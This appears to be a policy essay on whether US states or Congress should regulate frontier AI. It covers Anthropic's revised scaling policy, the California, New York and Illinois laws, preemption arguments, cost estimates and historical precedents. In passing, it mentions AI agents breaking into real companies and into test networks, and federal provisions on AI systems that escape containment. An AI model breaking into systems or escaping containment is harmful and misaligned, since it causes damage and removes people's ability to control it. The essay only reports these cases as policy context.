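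The company still promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. One is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The other is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the catastrophic risk, but its own protections are not yet as good as theirs. The promise does not cover a close race in which at least one rival is careless, which is the situation advocates of regulation fear most.

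The original policy had some effect. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and Anthropic developed better filters for questions about weapons to meet its own requirements. But Anthropic said it had been able to introduce those safeguards at reasonable cost, and it withdrew its promise when it expected the next steps to be much harder.

According to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a review by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word, and some concluded that no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* described a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up the AI race, which gives companies a reason to loosen them further.

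In November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the 2023 statement on extinction, released *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company". *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the centre accused Anthropic of weakening its scaling policy, lobbying to weaken safety bills, and warning about AI systems that build better AI systems while presenting them to investors as an advantage.

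Anthropic's own documents support the charge about the policy, but the company announced and explained the change, so the statement's claim that it "quietly" weakened its pledges is harder to accept. More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, including Max Tegmark, who wants much stricter control of AI, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build it as fast as possible. The signatures show wide distrust of Anthropic, but they don't show that the signers agree on a law.

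Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agrees with part of the criticism. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote in September that commercial incentives could spur "a race to the bottom" and that developers must slow down. In a November essay, he warned that big technology companies should not be trusted to regulate themselves, according to Stanton (2026) in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepted the point about incentives but noted that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow, and asked whether the industry should set the pace.

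The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic gradually reversed their bans on military uses of their models between 2024 and 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September and said the two companies cared more about beating their rivals than about safety.

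The same index gives reason to doubt that laws will solve the problem, since a company bound by one can still get poor marks. Mistral, which came last, is based in France and so subject to the European Union's AI Act. In a statement to Axios, reported in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Mistral objected that the index penalises developers of downloadable models, and said that letting a handful of companies decide in private what is safe is itself a risk. The index's makers campaign for stricter rules, so their grades are not neutral.

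Anthropic's change of policy is good evidence that a company can't be relied on to pause on its own when its rivals don't. It is weaker evidence for the laws states have passed, which require large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework but would not have forced Anthropic to keep its promise to pause. Anthropic's reasons for the change support stronger rules. In its new policy, the company says the best arrangement is probably for outside bodies to judge whether each leading developer has made an adequate case that its systems are safe.

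### Congress is slow and AI is not

Amodei (2026), in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compared legislators to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. He argued that in the several years Congress can take to pass a law, AI could go from an amusing toy to the equivalent of "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

The argument doesn't depend on that forecast, because AI has already advanced faster than lawmakers have acted. Between April and December 2026, the best AI models went from struggling with a weakly defended test network to reliably breaking into a much harder one. California took a year to go from Newsom's veto of SB 1047 to his signature on SB 53, and Congress has still passed nothing on catastrophic risk.

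Advocates often cite privacy as a precedent. Weinberg (2025), in *States should be allowed to regulate AI because realistically Congress won't*, pointed out that 144 countries had comprehensive national privacy laws, but the United States had none despite years of hearings and several scandals. Nineteen states had passed their own. Gabriel Weinberg has a commercial interest in the subject because he runs DuckDuckGo, a search company that markets itself on privacy, but the count comes from a professional association.

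The Center for AI Policy's *Congress Cannot Wait for Other Legislatures To Lead on AI* (2025) describes the same sequence in several areas of technology. Congress holds hearings, its bills stall, Europe legislates, and then California does. Unlike Weinberg, the group concluded that Congress should break the cycle rather than leave the work to California.

State politicians blame lobbying as well as slowness. Dougherty reported that Pritzker said at the signing of SB 315 that many in Washington were "captive to special interests that profit from the industry having no regulation". Mary Edly-Allen, the bill's senate sponsor, was also unwilling to wait for Congress. In an interview for The New Republic's *The States Leading the Way on Regulating AI*, Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53 as a California state senator, compared the repeated attempts at preemption to a zombie film because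 "it keeps coming back".

Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, helped with SB 53, and Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, another advocacy group, helped shape the Illinois law. The group Americans for Responsible Innovation, co-founded by former congressman Brad Carson, campaigned against the 2025 moratorium.

These advocates are not generally hostile to AI. Wiener calls himself a fan, and Calvin sees real promise in it. But Calvin worries that if regulation is delayed, companies will grow so fast, and become so embedded in people's lives, that they will be able to block meaningful oversight by the time the public demands it.

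### A bird in the hand

Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, is sceptical of AI regulation in general, yet in June 2025 he defended the RAISE Act. *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many* (Salib, 2025) begins by asking why several legal writers agreed that AI might soon cause disasters and that narrow laws against them were needed, but opposed such laws whenever a legislature was about to pass one. Kevin Frazier had just criticised the RAISE Act. Dean Ball had criticised SB 1047, and he and Alan Rozenshtein had called for Congress to preempt all state regulation of AI.

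The New York bill then had two main requirements for companies that spent at least $100 million on training. They had to publish a safety protocol and use "appropriate" safeguards against "unreasonable" risks of a disaster that killed more than 100 people or did over $1 billion in damage. The state's attorney general could sue a company that violated either requirement for $10 million to $30 million. New York later amended the law.

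Frazier had four main objections. The penalties might be too small for large companies and too large for small ones. The attorney general would have limited resources and might use them badly. Some terms were vague, and there might be too few independent auditors.

Salib replied that these objections were not exactly wrong but would apply to almost any law, including a federal one. All laws contain some vague words, every prosecutor has a limited budget, and the same fine always hurts a small company more than a large one. He thinks it makes sense to reject a state bill in favour of federal action only if the critic can describe a better law and has reason to think Congress will offer it.

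Salib also thought New York's bill was unusually mild. Its threshold spared nearly all start-ups, companies could choose their own safeguards, private parties couldn't sue, and the bill capped penalties. Frazier, Ball and Rozenshtein would probably agree that most proposed AI laws are much worse, so Salib asked why they expected Congress to produce a better one.

He also disagreed that Congress should preempt state laws to keep rules uniform, calling preemption "a solution to a problem we do not have". In June 2025 no state had a law on catastrophic AI risk, so the first could not conflict with another state's. Later laws might, but he argued that a state that wanted to protect its residents could copy New York's law more easily than it could write an incompatible one. If bad or clashing laws did spread, Congress could override them then.

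Finally, he saw no prospect of federal action. Trump had rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, and Vice President JD Vance had dismissed "hand-wringing about safety". The moratorium then before Congress would have lasted ten years. Blocking New York's bill would therefore mean having no law during years in which AI might change beyond recognition.

Most of this has held up. Eighteen months later, Congress has not passed a law on the subject. States that legislated later copied earlier state laws, even the definition of catastrophic risk.

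But two of Salib's premises no longer hold. Three states already have laws, so supporters of a fourth would have to show that it adds enough to justify another set of rules in what opponents already call a patchwork. There is also now a serious federal proposal, the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. It would require outside evaluators to assess AI companies' models and practices. A state law is worth less when a better federal one is within reach, but it is still worth having until Congress passes one.

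### States as testing grounds

In 1932, Supreme Court Justice Louis Brandeis wrote that a state could "serve as a laboratory" for new policies without risk to the rest of the country. An opinion article in Gulf Today applies the idea to AI, arguing that states are closer to the public, move faster and are better placed to test practical safeguards.

Illinois will run such a test when it starts requiring yearly audits in 2028. Frazier worried about a shortage of auditors, and legislators elsewhere will be able to see how many qualified firms there are, what they charge and whether they find problems. If the audits prove useless, Congress can leave them out of a federal law.

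States can't learn by experiment whether their laws prevent disasters. If the chance of an AI disaster were 1% a year and a law cut that risk by a twentieth, the law would prevent one disaster every 2,000 years on average. No legislature could detect that effect in its records. It could learn about costs and smaller incidents, which is useful but much less than supporters of an experiment usually hope for.

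Experimenting with state laws also means comparing places that have a rule with places that don't. That comparison is impossible if developers follow the strictest state's rule everywhere, as supporters of these laws hope.

### How three states could set the rules for fifty

Lawmakers who supported the laws estimate that California, New York and Illinois make up about 40% of the US AI market. The argument for a de facto national standard doesn't depend on the exact figure, because large developers are unlikely to abandon California, where many of them have their headquarters, to avoid publishing a safety framework.

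Whether a company follows a state's rule nationwide depends on the rule. A company could remind users in California that they are talking to a machine without doing the same for users in Texas. But a safety framework published on a website is public everywhere, and an audit is hard to confine to one state when people in every state use the same model. The main duties in the frontier laws are hard to limit to one state in this way, so these laws are more likely than most state AI laws to become a de facto national standard.

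Supporters point to earlier cases, including California's rules on car emissions. After California passed its Consumer Privacy Act in 2018, many companies applied its requirements nationally instead of building separate products for the other 49 states, according to Gulf Today. That same year, shortly after federal regulators repealed the national net neutrality rules, California passed its own law to stop internet providers from blocking or slowing particular websites. The Center for AI Policy says California in effect set the national standard after a federal judge upheld the state's authority in 2021.

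A standard can spread without achieving much. Weinberg argues that state privacy laws didn't hold back innovation, but admits that they haven't stopped large companies from violating privacy either. The same could happen with AI if every developer published a safety framework but none of the frameworks required anything difficult.

A de facto standard also lets legislators in three states make decisions for people in the other 47, who can't vote them out. Supporters see this as protecting people Congress has neglected, while opponents see it as seizing power the legislators have no right to.

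### How state laws could affect Congress

Weinberg argues that state laws give Congress "both a blueprint for action and further incentive" to legislate. A company that must comply with several state laws has a reason to ask for a single federal one, and Congress can copy whatever has worked in the states.

There are signs of this in two federal proposals from 2026, the FRONTIER Act and a draft bill that Anthropic circulated and that leaked in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports that both would preempt the three state frontier laws and require outside evaluations, as Illinois does. But the state laws may not be the cause, because AI agents broke into real companies that summer, which would have been reason enough for new bills.

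People who push for a federal law don't necessarily want a strong one. The Center for AI Policy warned that delay benefits companies because they know they can negotiate weaker rules when Congress acts. The moratorium proposed in 2025, for example, included no federal rules.

The last argument for acting early is that a state's mistakes need not be permanent, because Congress can correct them. Weinberg, like Salib, says that nothing prevents a future federal law from overriding state AI laws.

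The reassurance that Congress can remove a bad state law is also hard to reconcile with the claim that Congress is too slow to rely on. If Congress can't agree on a safety law, it may not agree to remove a bad state law either. Salib could answer that companies would lobby hard for removal, but many lobbied for the moratorium, and the Senate rejected it overwhelmingly. It is more reassuring that states can correct their own laws. New York amended the RAISE Act three months after its governor signed it, before any company had to comply.

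### What a long wait for Congress changes

Salib says that taking the law on offer maximises expected value, but he gives no figures. Simple arithmetic shows what his argument needs. Let r be the chance of a disaster in any year, L the loss it would cause, and f the share of the risk that a state law removes. The law's expected gain each year is

f × r × L.

As with any precaution, the law is worth having if this is more than its yearly cost, C, which includes paperwork and delays to useful products.

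Suppose, for illustration, that a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year and would cause $100 billion in losses, and that the law removes 5% of that risk. The expected benefit is 0.05 × 0.01 × $100 billion, or $50 million a year. The country would have a net gain of $30 million a year if the law costs $20 million a year, and a net loss of $30 million if it costs $80 million.

Now suppose Congress takes T years to replace the state law with a federal one. The state law's total value over that time is

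T × (f × r × L − C).

| Yearly cost of the state law | Congress acts after 4 years | Congress acts after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | $120 million gain | $300 million gain |
| $80 million | $120 million loss | $300 million loss |

A longer wait for Congress makes a state's decision matter more, but it doesn't make a bad law good. People who say that states must act because Congress won't still need to show that the state law would do more good than harm. If it would, Salib is right that the hope of a better law later is no reason to reject it now.

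This assumes the yearly figures stay the same. If the chance of disaster doubled to 2% as AI improved, the gain would rise to $100 million a year and even the $80 million law would pay for itself. Advocates who stress how fast AI is advancing are partly relying on the chance of disaster rising. But better safeguards could lower it.

The calculation changes more if the state law affects what Congress does. Suppose a good federal law would replace the state law and remove 20% of the risk at a cost of $50 million a year, for a net gain of $150 million a year. Suppose also that Congress would pass it after four years if there were no state law. The totals below cover ten years.

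| What happens | Before the federal law | After it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No state law | 4 years at $0 | 6 years at $150 million | $900 million |
| Good state law, no effect on Congress | 4 years at $30 million | 6 years at $150 million | $1,020 million |
| Good state law, Congress acts a year later | 5 years at $30 million | 5 years at $150 million | $900 million |
| Good state law, weaker federal law | 4 years at $30 million | 6 years at $50 million | $420 million |
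| Bad state law, Congress acts a year sooner | 3 years at −$30 million | 7 years at $150 million | $960 million |

In this example, a one-year delay cancels the entire benefit of the good state law. If the state law led Congress to settle for a federal law that removed only 10% of the risk, the country would be much worse off than if the state had done nothing. But a state law whose burdens outweigh its direct benefits could still be justified if it brought a good federal law forward by a year.

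A state law's effect on Congress can matter more than the law itself, and is the part people know least about. The law might make members of Congress feel less urgency, or give companies a reason to seek a weak federal law that overrides it. The federal bills of 2026 suggest that state laws have not taken the subject off Congress's agenda, but they are weaker evidence of how good an eventual federal law would be.

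### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed SB 315 before the Illinois legislature passed it in May 2026, according to Zimmermann (2026), *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*. Anthropic sent representatives to the signing. The state house passed the bill unanimously, and only five senators, all Republicans, voted against it.

OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed SB 1047 two years earlier. After California enacted SB 53, OpenAI asked Newsom to treat the company as compliant because it had signed a voluntary European code, according to The New Republic. OpenAI still prefers federal leadership, but its representative in Illinois, Caitlin Niedermeyer, also saw a role for Illinois, California and New York in "advancing aligned frameworks". She said this could create "a de facto national direction of travel". OpenAI's support seems to depend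 on the states keeping their rules similar.

Anthropic supported the Illinois law, but its leaked draft bill would have preempted that law. The draft would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. To block a dangerous model, the federal government would have had to persuade a court, and the court would have had to consider how blocking it would harm the developer, users and the public. Calvin said the bill made him "viscerally angry", and Bores criticised it too.

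It is consistent to support a state law and also want a federal law to replace it, but the advocates complained that this replacement would be weaker. The FRONTIER Act would set standards for the outside evaluators, whereas Anthropic's draft let them certify themselves and didn't allow the Commerce Department to set standards later. However, Hashim said the draft had better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on companies' security and on AI systems that escape containment. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, conceded that the preemption language was "not precise enough", and that the company said it would revise the bill.

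The companies' support shows that they can live with SB 315, which is evidence against the claim that such laws would cripple the industry. It is weak evidence that the law will make anyone safer. Large developers already published their own safety frameworks, so a rule that requires one adds little to their work and obliges their rivals to do the same.

But TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected that the audits would require private firms to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. A proposal in the Massachusetts senate would go further, making the largest developers hire independent evaluators to assess catastrophic risk every four months. It has put Anthropic at odds with Google and OpenAI, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*.

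## Why opponents want Congress alone to decide

In June 2024, while the California legislature was considering SB 1047, two critics of the bill argued in *Congress Should Preempt State AI Safety Legislation* that no state should pass such a law (Ball and Rozenshtein, 2024). Dean Ball was then a researcher at George Mason University, and Alan Rozenshtein is a law professor at the University of Minnesota. They said that a state was the wrong body to act on fears of catastrophe. They did not say those fears were wrong, although they were more optimistic themselves.

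SB 1047 would have applied to companies that spent more than $100 million training a model. They would have had to give "reasonable assurance" under oath that the model could not cause a mass-casualty attack or $500 million in damage to critical infrastructure. The bill would also have created a new state regulator.

### The argument of June 2024

Ball and Rozenshtein doubted that California could staff that regulator, given its $60 billion budget deficit and civil-service salaries. They also pointed out that state legislators can't see classified intelligence, which makes it hard for them to weigh safety against the harm of slowing an industry that matters to national security.

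Differing state laws would also burden a national industry. A frontier model costs so much to develop that its maker has to sell it everywhere, and so has to comply with every state's laws. Ball and Rozenshtein thought AI models should have one set of rules nationwide, just as electrical sockets are the same in every state.

Opponents considered representation the most fundamental problem with state regulation. Most of the leading AI companies are in California, so its legislature could decide how much risk to accept, and how much benefit to give up, for the whole country, even though most Americans can't vote there. California's SB 1047 would seem worthwhile to anyone convinced that a disaster was near, but Americans disagreed about whether one was.

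They also suggested that Congress might have chosen not to act. A bipartisan Senate group led by Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, heard the arguments about extinction, then recommended $32 billion for AI research and better enforcement of existing laws. It gave rules for models a low priority. Neither major presidential candidate was calling for such rules.

Ball and Rozenshtein rejected the idea that states can regulate first because Congress can always override a bad law, an argument Salib would make a year later. They objected that early decisions limit later ones, an effect called path dependence. AI companies make investment decisions years in advance. If a state rule led a company to build a $10 billion data centre abroad, the data centre would still be there after Congress overrode the rule three years later.

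Path dependence is a better reason to worry about SB 1047 than about the milder laws that states later passed. It can also count in favour of early rules, because if AI companies become too powerful to regulate, as Calvin fears, the absence of rules could become permanent.

### Models, uses and conduct

Ball and Rozenshtein did not want Congress to override every state AI law. They distinguished between laws according to what they regulate:

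- Model-level laws govern how companies develop and release models. Examples are licences, compulsory safety standards and most proposals to make developers liable for what users do.
- Use-level laws govern AI in a particular setting, such as a classroom, a police department or an insurance company.
- Conduct-level laws forbid an act, such as fraud, whatever tool a person uses to commit it.

Some opponents wanted Congress to preempt state laws that regulate AI models themselves and leave other state laws alone as far as possible. They argued that two states can reasonably differ on whether employers may use AI to choose staff, but a rule about how a company builds a model affects everyone who uses it. They admitted that rules on models overlap with rules on use and conduct, so even a careful federal law would displace some of the latter.

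They offered Congress three ways to do this. It could bar state laws that hinder the release of downloadable models, since few developers would publish weights if they were liable for what strangers did with them. It could reserve technical standards for federal agencies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology, while letting each state set standards for software it buys. Or it could limit state liability laws by presuming that users are responsible for what they do with a model, unless the evidence shows otherwise. After a car crash, courts can usually tell whether the brakes failed or the driver was looking at a phone, but nobody yet knew how to divide responsibility between an AI developer and a user.

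None of these options required Congress to pass its own safety rules. The proposal could have left the country with no rules specific to frontier models, the outcome advocates of state laws most want to avoid.

### How Ball's position changed

Ball soon accepted part of what SB 1047 had tried to do. After Newsom's veto, he said on a Lawfare podcast that transparency about safety plans was "just a good idea in general for the industry". He then spent five months in the Trump White House as the main staff writer of its AI Action Plan, according to 80,000 Hours.

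After leaving, he wrote a draft federal law, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025). Any company that had spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development over three years would have to publish a safety framework, including the conditions under which it would stop training or releasing a model. The draft's definition of catastrophic risk resembles the states' but starts at 100 deaths or serious injuries. Developers of language models with at least 25 million monthly US users would generally also have to publish the principles that govern their models' behaviour. The Federal Trade Commission would enforce both duties.

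In exchange, for three years states could not have imposed new duties on how developers train, test or release models in four areas: algorithmic pricing, discrimination, mental health and disclosure. Disclosure included safety assessments, so on a plain reading the pause would have covered much of what SB 53 requires. The federal duties would have remained after the pause expired.

In *Be It Enacted*, a piece in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, Ball argued that there was enough evidence to justify modest rules, since AI could help people carry out cyberattacks and misuse biology. But he thought detailed government instructions would probably do more harm than good. He conceded that preemption works best when people agree on the right federal rules, and that no such agreement existed.

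By June 2026 Dean Ball was praising the state laws. In The Cognitive Revolution's podcast interview *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, he called the transparency provisions of SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 "remarkably similar" and said they were "not creating a patchwork". That month he proposed turning state requirements for safety frameworks into federal law, with government-certified private auditors checking each company against its own framework. SmarterX's *The Government Says Its AI Testing Is Voluntary* summarises the proposal, which would regulate companies rather than individual models because models change too fast. A Carnegie Endowment (2025) paper had made a similar case, noting that American law already regulates banks and insurers as companies.

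Ball was about to join OpenAI, which had endorsed the Illinois law, so he is not a neutral source. But he had been one of the leading critics of state regulation, and he still wants a federal law. He now objects mainly to other kinds of state AI law.

### Security, competition and smaller companies

President Trump has argued for a single federal standard, saying that letting states clutter the rules for such an important industry is too risky in the race with China, ABC News reported. Kevin Frazier warned a House subcommittee in written testimony that "parochial, unneighborly state laws" could stall AI development and put the US lead in doubt. In Americans for Prosperity's *AFP Federal AI Preemption Coalition Letter* (2026), a coalition of free-market groups told Congress that even temporary preemption would help "safeguard national security".

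In *Congress Should Preempt Onslaught of State AI Laws*, Castro (2025) contrasted China's single national strategy with American companies' struggle to follow dozens of changing rules. Castro, who writes for the think tank Center for Data Innovation, added that the few people who understand AI policy can't advise on hundreds of state bills at once, and that one federal process would get more of their attention.

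The argument about China holds only if state rules would slow American developers enough to matter. A licensing scheme might do that, but a duty to publish a safety framework probably wouldn't. Concern for national security also doesn't favour having no rules. According to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), the White House dismissed the national security risks of AI for months while trying to preempt state safety laws, then changed its approach after Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026.

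Opponents also say that compliance favours large companies, because many of the costs are the same whatever a company's size. If a set of laws cost every developer $2 million a year, that would be 0.4% of revenue for a company with $500 million in sales but 0.004% for one with $50 billion. Ball's draft law says that start-ups and open-source developers suffer most from a patchwork of state laws.

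The frontier laws largely avoid this problem by applying their heaviest duties only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The objection is much stronger against laws with no such threshold. Hyperdimensional's *The AI Patchwork Emerges* (2026) describes a New York bill that would require the developer of any generative AI service, however small, to list the web address of every source of its training data.

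### How many state laws bind developers

People who warn of a patchwork of state laws often cite the number of bills. In 2025 state legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills and enacted 131, about one in nine, according to a count by the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, reported in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The National Conference of State Legislatures counted roughly 100 measures adopted or enacted, according to the Washington Examiner's *The high price of regulating AI*.

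Most of these bills required little or nothing of AI developers. Ball, who was reading them closely, called the vast majority harmless. Some set up committees to study AI, and others punished people who shared AI-generated child sexual abuse images.

Only two of the laws enacted in 2025, California's and New York's, dealt with catastrophic risk from frontier models. Illinois added a third in 2026. A few other laws bind developers for different reasons, including Colorado's 2024 law on discrimination by AI systems. In September 2025 the Carnegie Endowment found that only a few states were debating rules for developers, mostly about transparency. Other states had declined to copy Colorado's law, which the state's leaders were considering changing.

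The patchwork argument has become stronger since then. By June 2026 states had introduced more AI bills than in 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's policy director, quoted by ABC News. Ball wrote in January that he could no longer cover all the substantial bills, which dealt with subjects such as chatbots, child safety and pricing. In May CCIA asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill, arguing that it risked "creating a fragmented regulatory environment", but he signed it. Most of the growth in state bills is outside frontier safety.

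### Laws that differ and laws that conflict

A company can often obey two different laws by following the stricter one. If one state requires a report within ten days and another within five, a report within five days satisfies both. Laws conflict when obeying one means breaking the other, as would happen if one state required developers to publish the results of their weapons tests and another banned publication as a security risk.

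Conflicts between state laws would be especially serious if the laws governed how models are trained. In the Yale Journal on Regulation, Frazier pointed out that farmers can build separate pig pens to meet California's standards, but AI companies can't afford a separate training run for each state. If one state required developers to remove virology papers from their training data and another forbade it, no single model could be legal in both. None of the three frontier laws sets this kind of rule for training data.

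Ball expects state law on any subject to develop in one of three ways. States may converge on nearly identical laws, or they may settle on a few versions, with the strictest usually becoming the national standard, as happened with privacy. Occasionally they produce a real patchwork. He thinks the frontier laws are converging but sees a patchwork forming in other areas of AI law. For example, states have passed hundreds of laws on deepfakes, and Illinois has banned chatbots from providing mental health services. He finds it strange that campaigners for preemption concentrate on the frontier laws, which he considers the best drafted.

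The convergence may not last, because the Massachusetts proposal for evaluations every four months would go well beyond Illinois's yearly audits. A developer could still obey both laws, but the stricter one would in effect apply nationwide. The Washington Examiner article objects that companies have to "build the most restrictive rule set into every product". Supporters of the frontier laws hope for the same result. The dispute over these laws is more about who should choose the rule than about whether companies can comply.

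### What the cost estimates measure

The largest estimate of what state AI laws cost comes from CCIA, which lobbies for Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, according to CFO Dive. CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) counts only the benefit to the federal budget. The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's main business lobby, used an economic model to extend a study of Colorado's discrimination law to the whole country, according to its representative Jordan Crenshaw.

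Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a conservative think tank, asked language models to estimate how much work a law would create. *The Hidden Price Tag of California's AI Oversight Bill* (Rinehart, 2025) applies this method to a California bill on automated decisions, and AEI's *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* applies it to New York's frontier law. Rinehart had also compared the models' answers with official estimates, including one for a proposed federal reporting rule for AI developers.

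| Source | What it assessed | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| CCIA | Federal preemption of state AI laws | $600 billion gain to the federal budget by 2035 |
| Study used by the US Chamber | Colorado's discrimination law | 40,000 jobs and $7 billion in output lost in Colorado by 2030 |
| Rinehart | California's bill on automated decisions | $2 million to $6 million per company over ten years |
| AEI | Proposed federal reporting rule | 280 to 1,140 hours of work in the first year |

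CCIA attributes $561 billion of its total to extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. That figure depends on the group's assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption and how much AI raises productivity. Trevor Wagener, the economist who produced it, put the extra tax revenue over a decade at no more than $204 billion in another calculation. His two estimates differ by a factor of almost three, so neither is a secure basis for policy.

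The language models' estimates varied even more. The official figure for the federal reporting rule was 333 hours in the first year, while ChatGPT estimated 280, Grok 380 and Claude 1,140. AEI concluded that officials systematically underestimate costs, but ChatGPT's first-year estimate was lower than the official one.

Even high estimates of paperwork costs are small compared with the revenue of the companies concerned. If the paperwork for a frontier law took 11,400 hours, ten times Claude's estimate for the reporting rule, it would cost about $2.3 million at $200 an hour. That is less than 0.5 per cent of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue. This excludes the cost of delaying a product, which could be far higher.

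Core Points' *The AI Industry's Revealed Preference for a State Patchwork* argues that the industry's behaviour shows it can tolerate state laws. Venture capital investment in US AI start-ups rose by 85% in 2025, to $211 billion. That is weak evidence about the frontier laws, because none was in force until January 2026, and investment might have been higher without other state laws.

Its point about bargaining is better. If the patchwork threatened the industry's survival, companies would accept substantial federal rules to end it, but in 2025 many industry leaders backed a ten-year moratorium that included none. There have since been exceptions, such as Anthropic's leaked draft bill, which, despite its weaknesses, combined preemption with some federal requirements.

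### Whether Washington is better equipped

The federal government has expertise that states can't match. A state can't properly judge whether a model would help someone build a nuclear weapon if the relevant knowledge is classified. The Carnegie Endowment considered broad preemption unnecessary but thought the case for federal regulation was strongest for model development.

But access to experts doesn't guarantee good decisions. In June 2026 the Trump administration imposed export controls that took Anthropic's new Fable model off the market, with about 90 minutes' notice by Ball's account. Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) quotes him as saying that the government's requirements for approving models "change constantly and are always a secret". He said about 20 people were improvising the system, and that 15 of them knew little about AI. He wanted Congress and the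 public to be involved, so his criticism is a better argument against secret decisions by officials than against federal law.

State laws also need less expertise than Ball and Rozenshtein feared in 2024. Developers write their own safety frameworks, and Illinois will have private auditors check whether developers follow them. A state lawyer can probably show that a company broke a written promise to test a model before release. Showing that the promised tests were too weak would be much harder and would require the specialists that states struggle to hire.

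### Who decides how much risk to accept

Roughly four in five Americans cannot vote for the legislators who wrote the frontier AI laws, so Ball and Rozenshtein's objection about representation applies even if the laws are cheap to comply with, compatible and well drafted.

One reply is that doing nothing also imposes somebody's view of risk on everyone else. If no legislature acts, the executives of a few companies decide how carefully to test their models. Texans can't vote for those executives any more than they can for California's legislators, and an epidemic that began with a misused model would spread across state lines.

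This reply works well against anyone who uses the representation argument to defend having no rules, which would have been the result of the 2025 moratorium. But it doesn't show that California should decide. Texans and Californians both elect members of Congress, so Congress has a better claim to decide for the whole country than a state legislature or a company does.

Ball and Rozenshtein could answer that Congress had already decided the matter by choosing not to regulate. That was plausible in 2024, but a year later the Senate overwhelmingly rejected the moratorium. The vote did not endorse any state's law. Senator Blackburn, who proposed dropping the moratorium, objected that Congress had failed for decades to pass protections of its own. But after the vote, it is hard to argue that states are defying a national decision not to regulate AI.

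The objection is also stronger when a law takes more away from people in other states. Texans lose almost nothing when a company publishes its safety framework, which they can read too. But if a California rule kept a useful model off the market, Texans would lose the model without having a say in the rule. SB 1047 came closer to that, because a company unable to give the required assurance might not have released its model. The objection would regain much of its strength if a state began to require permission before release.

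## What past technologies show about when Congress should override the states

Some lawyers and policy researchers think the development of frontier models should eventually have one national rule, and that Congress should override only the state laws that rule replaces. They oppose both a broad ban on state AI laws and permanent state control. In *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025) based this view on a study of earlier technologies for the Carnegie Endowment. In *AI Federalism* (2025), Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a research group, reached similar conclusions from the history of aviation and electricity.

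Like Ball and Rozenshtein, they favour a national rule in the long run because developers sell the same models in every state. AI that assesses mortgage applications or drives cars is different, because states already regulate lending and roads and know local conditions.

The White House also calls AI development "an inherently interstate phenomenon", according to Biometric Update, but concludes that states should not regulate it at all. The middle position would keep state laws in force until Congress passed laws to replace them.

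### Cars, food and airlines

California set the country's first limits on car emissions in the early 1960s because of the smog over Los Angeles. Carmakers opposed the limits and, after losing, argued that California was a special case that no other state needed to copy. When New York and Pennsylvania began considering their own limits, the industry started asking for a national standard. Congress first authorized one in 1965, according to the National Research Council's *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006). Two years later, Congress barred states from setting their own.

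California got an exemption. A House committee removed it from the bill, but the full House overwhelmingly restored it, according to a history published by Stanford. The clause covered any state that had adopted its own standards before 30 March 1966, as quoted in a court opinion on Midpage, and only California qualified. The state still had to apply for a waiver each time, and by 2024 it had received more than 100, according to the Congressional Research Service's *California and the Clean Air Act (CAA) Waiver* (2024). A dozen other states later aligned their rules with California's. Carmakers had to meet two standards instead of fifty, and they found that tolerable. The arrangement is still in dispute, and a House bill introduced in 2025 would repeal California's power to seek waivers.

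Congress responded much faster to Vermont's 2014 law requiring labels on genetically modified food. The law took effect in July 2016, and less than a month later President Obama signed a federal law that barred such state rules and created a far weaker national labeling rule. Experts broadly agreed that the food posed no additional risk, and many thought prominent labels would confuse shoppers. Food companies also feared that Vermont's rule would spread. Connecticut and Maine had passed laws that would take effect once enough other states had similar ones, and about half the states had bills or ballot measures pending.

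Food manufacturers had lobbied Congress to override the states before, in the late 1980s, when many states were considering rules on nutrition labels. State leaders feared weak federal rules and distant enforcement, and the administration of George H. W. Bush doubted that preemption was necessary. Congress won the administration over by writing tough rules and letting states enforce them but not change them.

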